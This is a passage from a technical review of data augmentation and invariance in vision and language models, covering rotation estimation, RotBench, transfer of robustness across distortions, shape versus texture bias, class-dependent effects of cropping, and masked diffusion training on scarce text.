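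One method starts with a classifier trained on upright pictures and freezes its weights. A small add-on network takes the classifier's internal features as input and predicts one of 360 angles. To train the add-on, a program rotates upright pictures by known angles, so nobody has to label the angles by hand. The system estimates a picture's angle, rotates the picture back by that amount, and classifies it as usual.

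With this method, ResNet-50 classified 75.1% of upright pictures and 75.5% of rotated ones correctly, close to the original network's 76.5% on upright pictures. The method improves overall accuracy once about 6% of the pictures are rotated, compared with 35% for augmentation. It needs two passes through the classifier for each picture, but a small network using it can still be more accurate than a large one trained with augmentation, and use less compute.

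Rotating an image digitally means computing new pixels, which leaves faint traces that might reveal the angle, so the add-on could have relied on those traces. To check, Tuggener and colleagues printed seven ImageNet pictures, turned the paper to twelve angles and photographed it each time. The plain ResNet-50 classified 57% of the 84 photographs correctly, and the version with the add-on classified 96% correctly. Seven pictures is a small sample, but physical rotation leaves no such traces, so the add-on must be using the content of the picture.

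The method assumes that a picture has a right way up and that everything in it has rotated together. It would not help with a picture of a table where one cup stands and another lies on its side. It also does not handle an object that has turned to show its back.

### Training a network to name the angle

*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018) uses the rotation angle as the training label. In rotation prediction, a program turns each unlabelled picture by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and the network has to identify the angle. The hope is that a network can do this only by learning what things look like. For example, knowing that dogs stand on their legs helps it tell that a photograph of a dog is upside down.

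Rotation prediction trains a network to detect orientation, while rotation augmentation trains it to ignore orientation. A fully invariant network gives the same output for all four rotated versions of a picture, so it names the right angle a quarter of the time at best. Its average loss cannot fall below ln 4, or about 1.39, which it would get by assigning each angle a probability of 25%. To do better, its features have to retain orientation. A network can meet both aims if its internal features keep the angle and only the final classification discards it. Artificial mental rotation works roughly this way.

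Developers have recently revived the task for vision-language models. In *SSL4RL* (2025), it serves as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers. The model gets 1 for naming the right angle and 0 otherwise. In *SSL-R1* (2026), the model sees the original picture beside the rotated copy. This requires a somewhat different skill, because a model can compare two pictures without knowing which way up either should be.

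### RotBench

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models can tell how far a single picture has been rotated. They collected 350 photographs, cropped them to squares so that their proportions wouldn't reveal the rotation, and removed those with no clear right way up, such as a simple tabletop seen from above. Each model saw every photograph at four anticlockwise angles and chose one of the four each time, so random guessing would score 0.25. The scores below are for a subset of 50 photographs with subtler clues, the only ones with human scores for comparison.

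| Share correct | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5, asked to reason first | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The human scores are probably slightly too high, because they come from three people whose answers were also used to decide which doubtful photographs to keep, but the gaps are so large that this hardly matters. The models' near-perfect scores at 0° are less impressive than they look, because "upright" is the natural default answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised 95% of upright pictures as upright but only 3% of upside-down pictures as upside down.

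If a model always noticed that a picture was sideways but guessed the direction, its scores at 90° and 270° would add up to 1.00. The sums for the commercial models in the table run from 0.86 to 1.10, so most of them could be doing something close to this. GPT-4o has trouble with direction. When Niu and colleagues gave it only sideways pictures and asked which way they had been turned, it answered "anticlockwise" for 248 of the 300 anticlockwise pictures and 259 of the 300 clockwise ones. GPT-5 did considerably better when it had only those two options, so its low scores must also have another cause. Niu and colleagues report that it often confuses sideways pictures with upright or upside-down ones.

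Much of GPT-4o's difficulty is confined to sideways pictures, so voting across rotated copies can correct its answers. The researchers turned each picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asked GPT-4o for the angle of each version, subtracted the extra turn from each answer and took a majority vote. If a picture starts at 270°, the four versions are at 270°, 0°, 90° and 180°, and GPT-4o is usually right about the ones at 0° and 180°. Subtracting the extra turns of 90° and 270° from those answers gives 270° both times, so the correct angle has two votes. Voting raised GPT-4o's score at 270° from 0.21 to 0.86, but it takes four times as many calls to the model and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

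### Can fine-tuning teach the angle?

Niu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the angle, using 1,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and tested it on RotBench's larger set of 300 photographs. Accuracy stayed high on upright pictures and rose from 0.05 to about 0.8 on upside-down ones. But accuracy at 90° and 270° swung back and forth throughout training, with one falling whenever the other rose. The model seems to have learned to recognise sideways pictures, but its answer about the direction kept changing.

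Niu and colleagues suspect that the model's image encoder, which turns pixels into features, may not represent the difference well enough. That is possible, but photographs clearly contain the information, since the add-on for artificial mental rotation recovers the angle well enough to restore nearly all of a classifier's accuracy. That add-on was trained on ImageNet's million or more pictures and had direct access to the classifier's features. Niu and colleagues used a thousand photographs and a light form of fine-tuning, which may have been too little.

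A master's thesis by Mithila (2026), *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, reports a more optimistic result. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on rotated pictures made its descriptions 100% consistent across four angles. The thesis also documents errors in a different, newer model, Google's Gemma-3, which sometimes described a person in a rotated photograph as an animal.

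The training data came from four photographs at four angles each, which would make 16 examples, although the thesis gives the number as 24. Mithila tested the model on rotated versions of the same four photographs. A model that had memorised four descriptions would pass this test, so the result is no evidence of invariance on new pictures. It is also doubtful that the model's descriptions were consistent on these four. The thesis says that the tuned model always recognised a young man in an olive-green beanie, but a sample of its output for that photograph describes a bearded man in a yellow hat and mentions a second person. Even if the result were sound, it would not contradict RotBench, because the thesis tested whether descriptions stay the same, not whether the model can name the angle.

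### Recognising a rotated copy

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The images ranged from photographs to handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 scripts, some familiar and some obscure.

A model can name the object in a photograph without noticing that the picture has been rotated. Qwen3-VL-8B named the object correctly in 100% of cases, including when one of the two pictures was rotated, but it recognised only 0.5% of genuine rotations, answering "no" almost every time. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the rotations, so at least one newer commercial model has largely solved this task for photographs.

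The models did worse on characters than on photographs. In Omniglot, GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of genuine rotations and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55%. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar content and lack a general grasp of geometry. The gap between photographs and characters fits that view, but the two tests are not quite comparable, because the photographs were rotated only by multiples of 90° and the characters by 10° to 90°. Other results fit the view less well. For example, GPT-5.2 recognised only 53% of rotations of printed English letters in Times New Roman, which must be far more familiar to it than most of Omniglot.

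Part of the problem may be a bias against answering "yes". After two worked examples, GPT-5.2 recognised 73% of rotated Braille characters, up from 8%, while its accuracy in rejecting false pairs fell only from 100% to 92%. There were just 26 Braille characters, but such a large improvement from two examples suggests that the model could already do much of the comparison and was misjudging what counted as a match.

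### Predicting what a turn would show

In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine fairly small open models how a string of one to five characters would read after a half-turn. They used only characters that are still valid when rotated. The correct answer comes from reversing the order and then rotating each character, so 68 becomes 86 and then 89.

Seven of the nine models could read about 90% or more of the strings, both before and after rotation. None predicted more than 6.1% of the rotated strings correctly. Reading the rotated version is easy here because it shows an ordinary number, such as 89. The low prediction scores are more informative. Vision alone doesn't explain them, since the models also did badly when they received the string as text instead of an image.

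The researchers examined the internal state of only one model, Qwen3.5-VL-9B. While it was working on a prediction, its internal state came to resemble its state when reading the rotated picture, but shifted back towards the original string in the last layers. A larger model that wrote out the two steps of the rule would probably do much better.

RotBench tested only models from 2025 or earlier. More recent evidence concerns objects that turn within a scene, a related but different problem. *Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) found that nine open models were right 84.2% of the time on average about whether an object had rotated. When they had to judge roughly how far, they scored 39.2%, against 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. Commercial models did better overall, but they too still seem much better at detecting a rotation than at estimating its size.

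### When a turn changes the right answer

All the methods that aim for invariance assume that rotation preserves an image's label, but sometimes it doesn't. A half-turn changes a 6 into a 9 and makes a left-pointing arrow point right. Rotation can also change the answer to a question about which object is above another, as Saxena and colleagues' vertical flips did.

In medical scans, the effect of rotation depends on what the label records. A chest X-ray normally shows the patient's left lung on the right side of the picture, and a half-turn moves it to the left side. The label "shadow in the left lung" is still true, but a model must detect that the picture is upside down to tell which lung is which. A label such as "shadow in the upper right of the image" becomes false. Mirror reflection is riskier than rotation because the result can look like an upright X-ray of a patient whose heart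 is on the right side of the chest.

Practitioners usually limit the angle of rotation as a precaution. Rotating digits by up to 45° in either direction, for example, doesn't make a 6 look like a 9. But a single limit suits some classes better than others. Starfish appear in photographs at every angle and houses only upright, so a range narrow enough for houses leaves out rotations that would be useful for starfish.

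Mahan, Kvinge and Doster (2021), in *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, let the network learn a separate range for each class. They built on Augerino, an earlier method that learns one range for the whole dataset. Augerino draws each angle evenly between −θ and θ and treats θ as another number to adjust during training. Its loss for one example is the usual classification loss ℓ minus a bonus for a wider range:

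ℓ − λθ²

Without the bonus, θ would tend to shrink towards zero, because rotation makes the training pictures harder to fit. With the bonus, the range grows until the penalty for extra mistakes outweighs it. The constant λ sets the size of the bonus. Mahan and colleagues replaced θ with a separate θₖ for each class k. At test time the class is unknown, so the network first classifies the original picture, then makes several rotated copies using the range for the class it predicts, and averages its outputs for those copies.

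In the first test, 6s and 9s in MNIST were rotated by up to 45° either way and all other digits by any angle. Augerino learned a single range of about 120° either way, which is far too wide for 6s and 9s, and scored 96.9%. The version with separate ranges scored 97.5%.

The results were worse on natural photographs. Mahan and colleagues picked ten classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They expected five of them, including crabs and sunflowers, to appear at many angles, and the other five, including houses and roads, at only one. The method mostly learned sensible ranges of angles. It even learned a narrow range for clocks, apparently because many of the pictures showed clock towers. It also classified crabs better than Augerino at every angle, but its accuracy over all ten classes was 72.5%, compared with 77.6% for Augerino. Mahan and colleagues think a stronger network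 and longer training would close the gap, but they did not test this.

Separate rotation ranges also make orientation a clue to the class. If a program turns crabs upside down during training but never houses, the network can learn that an upside-down object is more likely to be a crab. A developer wants this for 6 and 9, because orientation is the main difference between them. But with crabs and houses, the augmentation has created another shortcut, which can mislead the network when someone photographs a house with the phone upside down.

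## Does practice with one alteration carry over to other alterations or other classes?

The proposal depends on practice carrying over to changes the model did not train on. Training on noisy pictures would have to help with blurred ones, and a model that has seen most animals at every angle, but horses only upright, would have to recognise a tilted horse. Researchers have found some carry-over of both kinds, but mostly where the new pictures resemble something in the training data.

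### Training on one distortion at a time

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, including blur, low contrast, rotation and two kinds of noise, then tested every network on all of them. They sorted ImageNet pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as bird, bottle and truck, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Human participants saw each distorted picture for a fifth of a second and chose from the same 16 categories.

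The specialised networks beat people by a large margin on the distortions they had trained on. On other distortions, the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes did harm. The worst failures involved the two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount to the brightness of every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of pixels fully black or white. To a person both look like static, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. (The uniform-noise pictures were also grey and low in contrast, so the two sets differed in slightly more than the noise.)

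A wider mixture of distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks, each on every kind of picture except one of the two kinds of noise. The networks did well on the kinds they had trained on but got only 11 to 14% right on the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise got more than 70%. This is stronger evidence against carry-over than the earlier result, in which shifts and reflections lowered accuracy on negatives, because these networks had trained on the other kind of noise, which is closely related to the missing one.

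Networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion improved on a few distortions they hadn't been trained on. But they had also trained for twice as long, and a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with the extra time, so adding the second distortion may explain little of the improvement.

People coped better than standard ImageNet networks with most of the distortions, which shows that broad robustness is possible. Practice may still have helped them, since anyone who has driven through snow or watched a badly tuned television has seen noisy pictures, although probably not these exact distortions.

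### Similar alterations help, dissimilar ones mostly don't

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, worked out when practice carries over, starting with motion blur. Training on shifts and other geometric changes made CIFAR-10 networks better at recognising blurred pictures, but training on colour changes did not, although neither kind of training included any blur. Their program superimposed several altered copies of a picture, and a few shifted copies combined this way look a lot like motion blur.

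To measure such resemblances, they used the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier. Let h(x) be that layer's features for picture x. They describe an alteration t by how far it moves the features on average:

f(t) = E[ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest alteration a that the scheme produces:

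d = minₐ ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖

where c is a random example of the corruption. The formula uses the nearest alteration and not the average one because a network seems to need only a few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. They had expected this, on the grounds that networks can often memorise rare training examples. That is an awkward explanation for anyone who hopes that augmentation will stop models from memorising.

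Mintun and colleagues trained networks on all 512 possible combinations of nine basic alterations and tested them on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between the networks' error and the distance from the training alterations to the corruption was above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

Researchers usually test robustness on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with 15 computer-generated corruptions, and leave those exact corruptions out of training. Mintun and colleagues argue that this is not enough if the training includes something that looks similar to them. They built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like the standard ones, while matching the overall difficulty. An ordinary network got 58.1% of pictures wrong on the standard set and 57.7% on the new one. The table gives the reduction in errors compared with that network.

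| Added to training | Fewer errors, standard corruptions (points) | Fewer errors, dissimilar corruptions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Pictures restyled as paintings | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patches of random noise | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (overlaid simple alterations) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Training with patches of noise lost almost all of its benefit on the new corruptions, while AugMix kept more than half. The last row comes from a ready-made model whose training also differed in other ways. Five robust models that don't depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions were not simply harder.

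Broad mixtures therefore produce some general robustness, but it is uneven. The error rate of the model in the last row was 31 points lower than the ordinary model's on single-frequency noise, a regular ripple across the picture, but only about two points lower on "inverse sparkles". A developer who expected inverse sparkles would have learned little from the average.

### Replacing textures with paint

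A more ambitious approach is to make a whole type of clue useless, so that the network has to use a better one. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tried this with textures such as fur, feathers or elephant skin. They suspected that networks recognise objects largely by texture and make little use of overall shape.

Stylized-ImageNet contains every photograph in ImageNet, restyled as a painting. A program turns a photograph and a painting into feature maps, adjusts the average and spread of each of the photograph's maps to match the painting's, and converts the result back into a picture. A restyled lemur keeps roughly its outline but consists of brushstrokes. The program picked each painting at random from a collection of 79,434 and kept the photograph's label, so the new texture, like the recoloured ground under the cows and camels,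 carried no information about the class.

The restyling removed much of the small-scale information. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with BagNets, networks that use only small patches and cannot relate distant parts of a picture. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of restyled ones after training on them. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the restyled set by the same measure.

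To find out which clue a network prefers, they made 1,280 cue-conflict images, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They used a different restyling method for these images, so that a network could not do well just because it was used to the first method. With N for the number of answers that match each clue, the score is

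shape bias = N(shape) / ( N(shape) + N(texture) )

People's shape bias was 95.9% and an ordinary ResNet-50's was 22%. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, the same kind of network scored 81%.

That network also did better than the ordinary one on almost every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried, including uniform noise and low contrast, without having trained on any of them. Blur was the exception, perhaps because paintings are full of sharp edges. Training on restyled and ordinary pictures together improved accuracy on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C and lowered the benchmark's overall error index from 76.7 to 69.3.

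Training on restyled pictures alone reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture recovered most of this loss, and a final round on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above where it began. The network also became better at locating objects. These results strongly supported the proposal, because an easily made alteration had apparently made the network use the content and had improved it in ways the training had not targeted.

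### Was shape the reason?

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the new robustness to the network's preference for shape, because noise and snow spoil an object's texture and leave its shape mostly intact. But training on thousands of painting styles also gives the network practice with a wide variety of small-scale changes. That practice could have made it robust, with the preference for shape as a side effect.

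Separating these explanations requires training that raises shape bias without adding a variety of styles. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi and colleagues (2021) trained networks on different combinations of photographs, edge drawings and restyled pictures. They found no clear link between shape bias and robustness to corruption. Robustness depended on restyling instead, and they concluded that the variety of styles produced it. This is better evidence about the cause than the original experiment, in which shape bias and variety rose together.

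The results on dissimilar corruptions support the same conclusion. The gain from training on restyled pictures fell from 5.7 points to 1.9, which would be surprising if the network had switched to a clue that most corruptions leave intact. Mintun and colleagues suggest that restyling helps mainly against fine-grained noise, and that their new set of corruptions contains less of it.

A high shape bias may not require paintings. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), networks followed shape most of the time when their training pictures were cropped less severely and altered with colour changes, noise and blur. A tight crop often cuts off an object's outline, so heavy cropping may teach a network to rely on texture.

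"Shape" also may not mean the same thing for these networks as for people. A BagNet that processed images in patches of 33 × 33 pixels still had the right answer among its top five for 48.9% of restyled pictures, so many local clues must remain after restyling, presumably features such as eyes, ears and wheels. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged animal silhouettes so that the local outline stayed the same but the parts no longer fitted together properly. This made the animals harder to recognise for people but not for the networks, including one trained on restyled pictures.

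The test images also have problems. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that their "textures" include colour and pieces of outline. This is plausible, because for man-made objects the original researchers often used a picture of many copies of the object as its texture. A network that answers "bottle" when shown a texture made of bottles may have recognised the shape of a small bottle. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows further examples, with contours drawn over the images to mark shapes that came from the texture picture. The 2025 paper also questions the human score, since participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape.

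The formula for shape bias also ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. If a network names the shape in 20 images out of 100, the texture in 5, and neither in the other 75, its shape bias is 80%. The score can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures, even if it is no better at recognising shapes.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* instead suppresses one type of information at a time and measures how much accuracy a model loses. On this test, standard convolutional networks depended mostly on local shape, though newer designs and training methods reduced that dependence. Models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite images depended more on texture.

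Suppression and conflict tests measure different things. A conflict test shows which clue a model follows when two clues point to different answers, but the model may still be able to use the other clue when it is the only one available. A suppression test measures how much a model relies on a clue when nothing conflicts with it. However, removing a clue also makes the picture look unfamiliar, and networks often fail on unfamiliar pictures for that reason alone, as Geirhos and colleagues had already noticed in their tests with silhouettes and edge drawings. So the two results may both be right. An ordinary ResNet-50 can label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant and still lose more accuracy when local shapes are suppressed than when textures are.

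### From common classes to rare ones

Carry-over between classes would be just as useful as carry-over between alterations. Most photo collections contain many pictures of a few classes and few of the rest. If a network could learn from the common classes that lighting and viewing angle don't change what an object is, it would need far fewer pictures of the rare ones.

In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether practice with an alteration carries over from one class to another. They used handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, with 4,828 training pictures in the largest class and five in the smallest. In one version they rotated every picture once by a random angle. In others they varied the brightness of the background or the thickness of the strokes. Each change affected every class in the same way, so a network could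 in principle learn about it from the large classes and apply what it learned to the rest.

They measured invariance by comparing the probabilities P that a network assigns to the classes before and after an alteration. For a picture x and an altered version x′, the score is

E[ D( P(·|x) ‖ P(·|x′) ) ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A fully invariant network scores zero.

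For all three alterations, the networks were much less invariant on small classes than on large ones. Showing the rare classes more often during training helped somewhat, but it only repeats the same few pictures at the same few angles. Zhou and colleagues also built training sets in which every class had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes differed only in having more altered copies of them. The networks were still less invariant on the small classes, because those classes had less variety in the alteration itself.

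Augmentation solves this when a developer can program the alteration, such as rotation, because the program can apply it to pictures from every class. Changing the weather behind a traffic sign is much harder to program. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained an image generator to learn how pictures vary across the whole dataset, and used it to make new versions of pictures from rare classes. On traffic signs, adding this to their best existing method raised average accuracy per class from 77.3% to 81.4%. On the characters with varying strokes, it raised the average from 50.4% to 56.8%, compared with 60.4% for a network trained with the true alteration.

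The generator could reduce accuracy on common classes, which already had enough real variety, so Zhou and colleagues usually used it only on rare ones. They did not try to teach it rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that could learn it. The generator also did not improve results on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of more than 8,000 species, where it probably could not reliably alter a picture without changing the species.

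*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) reports a more encouraging result. It trained networks on artificial pictures with chosen alterations, then reused them for a new task. Whether the training alterations matched those in the new task mattered more than the number of training pictures, the design of the network, or how closely the old and new objects were related. So an invariance can carry over to new classes. The result for rare characters may differ because those characters were already in the training set at a handful of angles, and a network could learn them in a way that worked only at those angles. However, a network trained on objects that were shifted, resized and colour-inverted would not be prepared for a task that needs some other invariance.

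### Why a network does not infer the rule

*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation for poor transfer between classes. It begins with an experiment on MNIST digits, each rotated to eight evenly spaced angles. The training set contains nine digits at all eight angles and the tenth, say 5, at every angle except upright. A network that had learned to generalise rotation across digits would recognise an upright 5.

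Three common types of network did much worse on the missing pictures than on ordinary test pictures, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. Accuracy did improve as the number of angles grew, but gradually, with no sudden jump of the kind one might expect if the network had discovered a rule. (The test is slightly unfair when the missing digit is 6 or 9, since the two share a shape.)

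The theory treats a very wide network as a kernel machine. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two pictures, and here the network's design fixes it before training starts. The machine predicts the label of a new picture from its similarities to the training pictures. Take two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with N rotated pictures each, and arrange all the pictures in a circle so that the classes alternate. Perin and Deny assume that the similarity of two pictures depends only on how far apart they are on the circle. If one picture is missing from training, the error in its predicted label is

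ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, and ⟨1/λ⟩ is the average of their inverses. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the kernel responds to one pattern of labels round the circle, and the patterns range from slowly changing to quickly changing. λ_N is the eigenvalue for the fastest-changing pattern, +1, −1, +1, −1, which is the correct labelling. The predicted label has the right sign whenever ε is below 1.

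For example, suppose there are four pictures, showing two digits at two angles each. Each picture has similarity 1 to itself, a to the same digit at the other angle, and b to either picture of the other digit. The eigenvalues are then 1 + a + 2b, 1 − a (twice) and λ_N = 1 + a − 2b.

| Similarity to the same digit, rotated (a) | Similarity to the other digit (b) | Error ε | Missing picture |
|---|---|---|---|
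| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.80 | Right, narrowly |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.01 | Wrong |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Right |

In the second row, a rotated digit looks more like the other digit than like its own unrotated copy, as an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. The training data include the other digit at both angles, which could show that rotation doesn't change a digit's class, but the calculation only compares similarities and doesn't use that fact. In the last row, the network is designed to treat a digit and its rotated copy as identical, so 1 − a is zero, the average of the inverses is infinite, and the error is zero.

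The model correctly classifies a picture left out of training when the classes look different enough, or when the training angles are close enough together that a neighbouring angle reveals the class. This fits the earlier finding that closely spaced training angles removed the dip in accuracy between them.

Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't already built into their design. This seems too strong for networks in general, because the theory assumes infinite width and features that do not change during training, whereas real networks learn features. Perin and Deny acknowledge that larger datasets, other designs or pretraining on matched pairs of altered pictures might give different results. One of their own networks, a convolutional network that averages its features over the whole picture, made very small errors on rotations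 missing from its training, although its design does not guarantee this. They also cite theoretical work showing that if many networks are trained on every alteration of every example, their average output changes predictably even for pictures unlike the training data. The pessimistic conclusion applies to partial augmentation, which is what most developers have for changes such as viewpoint or weather.

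### Better on average, worse for some classes

Augmentation can also spread harm from one class to another. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, studied random cropping, which trains the network on a randomly chosen part of each picture. They varied the minimum crop size from the whole picture down to 8% of it and averaged the results over 20 ResNet-50 networks at each setting.

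Smaller crops raised average accuracy on ImageNet, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The effect could carry over to a new task. When the networks were reused to identify species in iNaturalist, accuracy on one class was 70% if the original training had not used cropping and 30% if it had.

These are extreme cases picked from thousands of classes, so a statistical test gives a better idea of how common the harm is. At the 99% confidence level, ResNet-50 did worse with cropping on 26 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes (2.6%). Chance alone would produce about ten if cropping made no difference to any class, and fewer if it helped most of them, so the effect is real but limited to a small minority. Of two newer designs, a vision transformer did worse on 0.7% of classes and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on none. *A data-centric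 approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) found similar harm in convolutional networks on other datasets, and a different, generally milder pattern in a vision transformer.

Part of the explanation is that cropping, like rotating digits, preserves the label for some classes but not others. Balestriero and colleagues showed cropped pictures to six trained networks. Some classes remained recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise once about half of it was gone. When training without crops of the classes that suffered, they found that accuracy on those classes fell just as much as before, because the crops of the other classes were enough to cause the damage.

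Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, explain why augmentation lowers accuracy on some classes. Using more careful labels that allow several correct answers per picture, they found that most of the affected classes are ambiguous, often appear together with another class, or are hard to tell apart from a closely related one. Many of the apparent losses were not really mistakes. For example, a graduation photograph usually shows both an academic gown and a mortarboard (the flat cap), which are separate ImageNet classes, but the original label names only one.

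This also explains why the remedy failed. If a program crops a photograph labelled "mortarboard" so that only the gown is visible, the network learns to call gowns mortarboards. Leaving the pictures labelled "academic gown" uncropped does not prevent that. A developer has to change the cropping of the class that the network wrongly predicts, and Kirichenko and colleagues report that adjusting augmentation by class based on such confusions improved accuracy on the classes where it had fallen.

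*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding about cropping to methods that blend two training pictures into one. Balestriero and colleagues found an even wider effect from weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps a network's weights small and involves no altered pictures. It harmed 15.3% of classes in ResNet-50 at the 99% level. Treating classes differently could also improve accuracy considerably. With the standard setting for cropping, ResNet-50 reached 77.1% on ImageNet, and the best single setting gave 77.3%. If each class could have the accuracy it reached under its own best setting, the average would be 79.4%, though no single network achieved this.

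## Does hiding words or image patches stop a model from memorising?

Masking removes part of the input, whereas the alterations covered so far mostly change it. Hiding a new random selection on every pass through the data delays overfitting, but strong weight decay provides most of the same benefit without changing the data. It is also doubtful that random masking stops a model from copying a text word for word once the text has appeared often enough. A developer can prevent most copying by never training the model to predict certain words of a passage, and the model still learns much of what the passage is about.

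### One sentence, three training losses

Take the sentence "The old cat slept on the warm mat" and treat each of its eight words as one token. In next-token prediction, the model sees "The" and must predict "old", then sees "The old" and must predict "cat", and so on up to "mat". Each prediction has the same logarithmic loss as in the cow and camel example. If x₁, …, x_L are the tokens of a text and p stands for the model's probabilities, then

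next-token loss = − Σᵢ log p( xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ )

where i runs from 2 to L. The model never sees anything to the right of the word it is predicting, and the loss counts every word after the first.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, trains on blanks instead. A program picks about 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a blank symbol. Suppose it hides "cat" and "warm" (a larger share than usual, because the sentence is short). The model sees "The old ___ slept on the ___ mat" and predicts the two missing words, using the words on both sides. With x̃ for the text with blanks, M for the set of hidden positions, and E for the average over random choices of what to hide,

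BERT-style loss = − E[ Σ_{i in M} log p( xᵢ | x̃ ) ]

If the model gives "cat" a probability of 20% and "warm" 5%, the two losses are 1.61 and 3.00. The total is 4.61, because the six visible words don't contribute to the loss.

A masked diffusion model extends this method so that it can write whole texts. For each training text, the program first draws a share r at random between 0 and 1, then hides each token with probability r:

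masked diffusion loss = − E[ (1/r) Σ_{i in M} log p( xᵢ | x̃ ) ]

Dividing by r scales the loss up to the length of the whole text. If r is 0.25 and the program hides the same two words, the loss is 4.61 / 0.25 = 18.4, which is the total loss for eight words at the hidden words' average of 2.30. Because r is sometimes close to 1, the model also trains on texts that are almost entirely blank. To write something new, it starts with only blanks and fills them in over several steps.

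Next-token prediction gives the model the same seven problems on every pass over the sentence, whereas random masking gives it different ones. The program can hide "cat" and leave any selection of the other seven words visible, which makes 2⁷ = 128 versions of that problem, and 1,024 for all eight words. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison for a text of L tokens, which has 2^L masked versions but only L beginnings, and adds that not every masked version teaches the model something different.

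All 128 versions of the problem have the same answer, though. Masking makes memorisation harder because any particular clue may be hidden, but a model that has stored the whole sentence can still fill in any blank in it.

### Masked diffusion when text is scarce

Developers usually train large language models on most of their text only once or a few times. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model trains on a small collection many times. They trained 100 next-token models and 100 masked diffusion models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text for up to 800 passes.

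The next-token models learned faster. After one pass over the 100 million tokens, at the model size that earlier research recommends for a single pass, their loss on new text was 7.07, compared with 10.65 for masked diffusion. With more passes, masked diffusion did better. The best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and further training made such models worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting. The difference of 0.16 means the diffusion model gave the right token about 17% more probability on (geometric) average.

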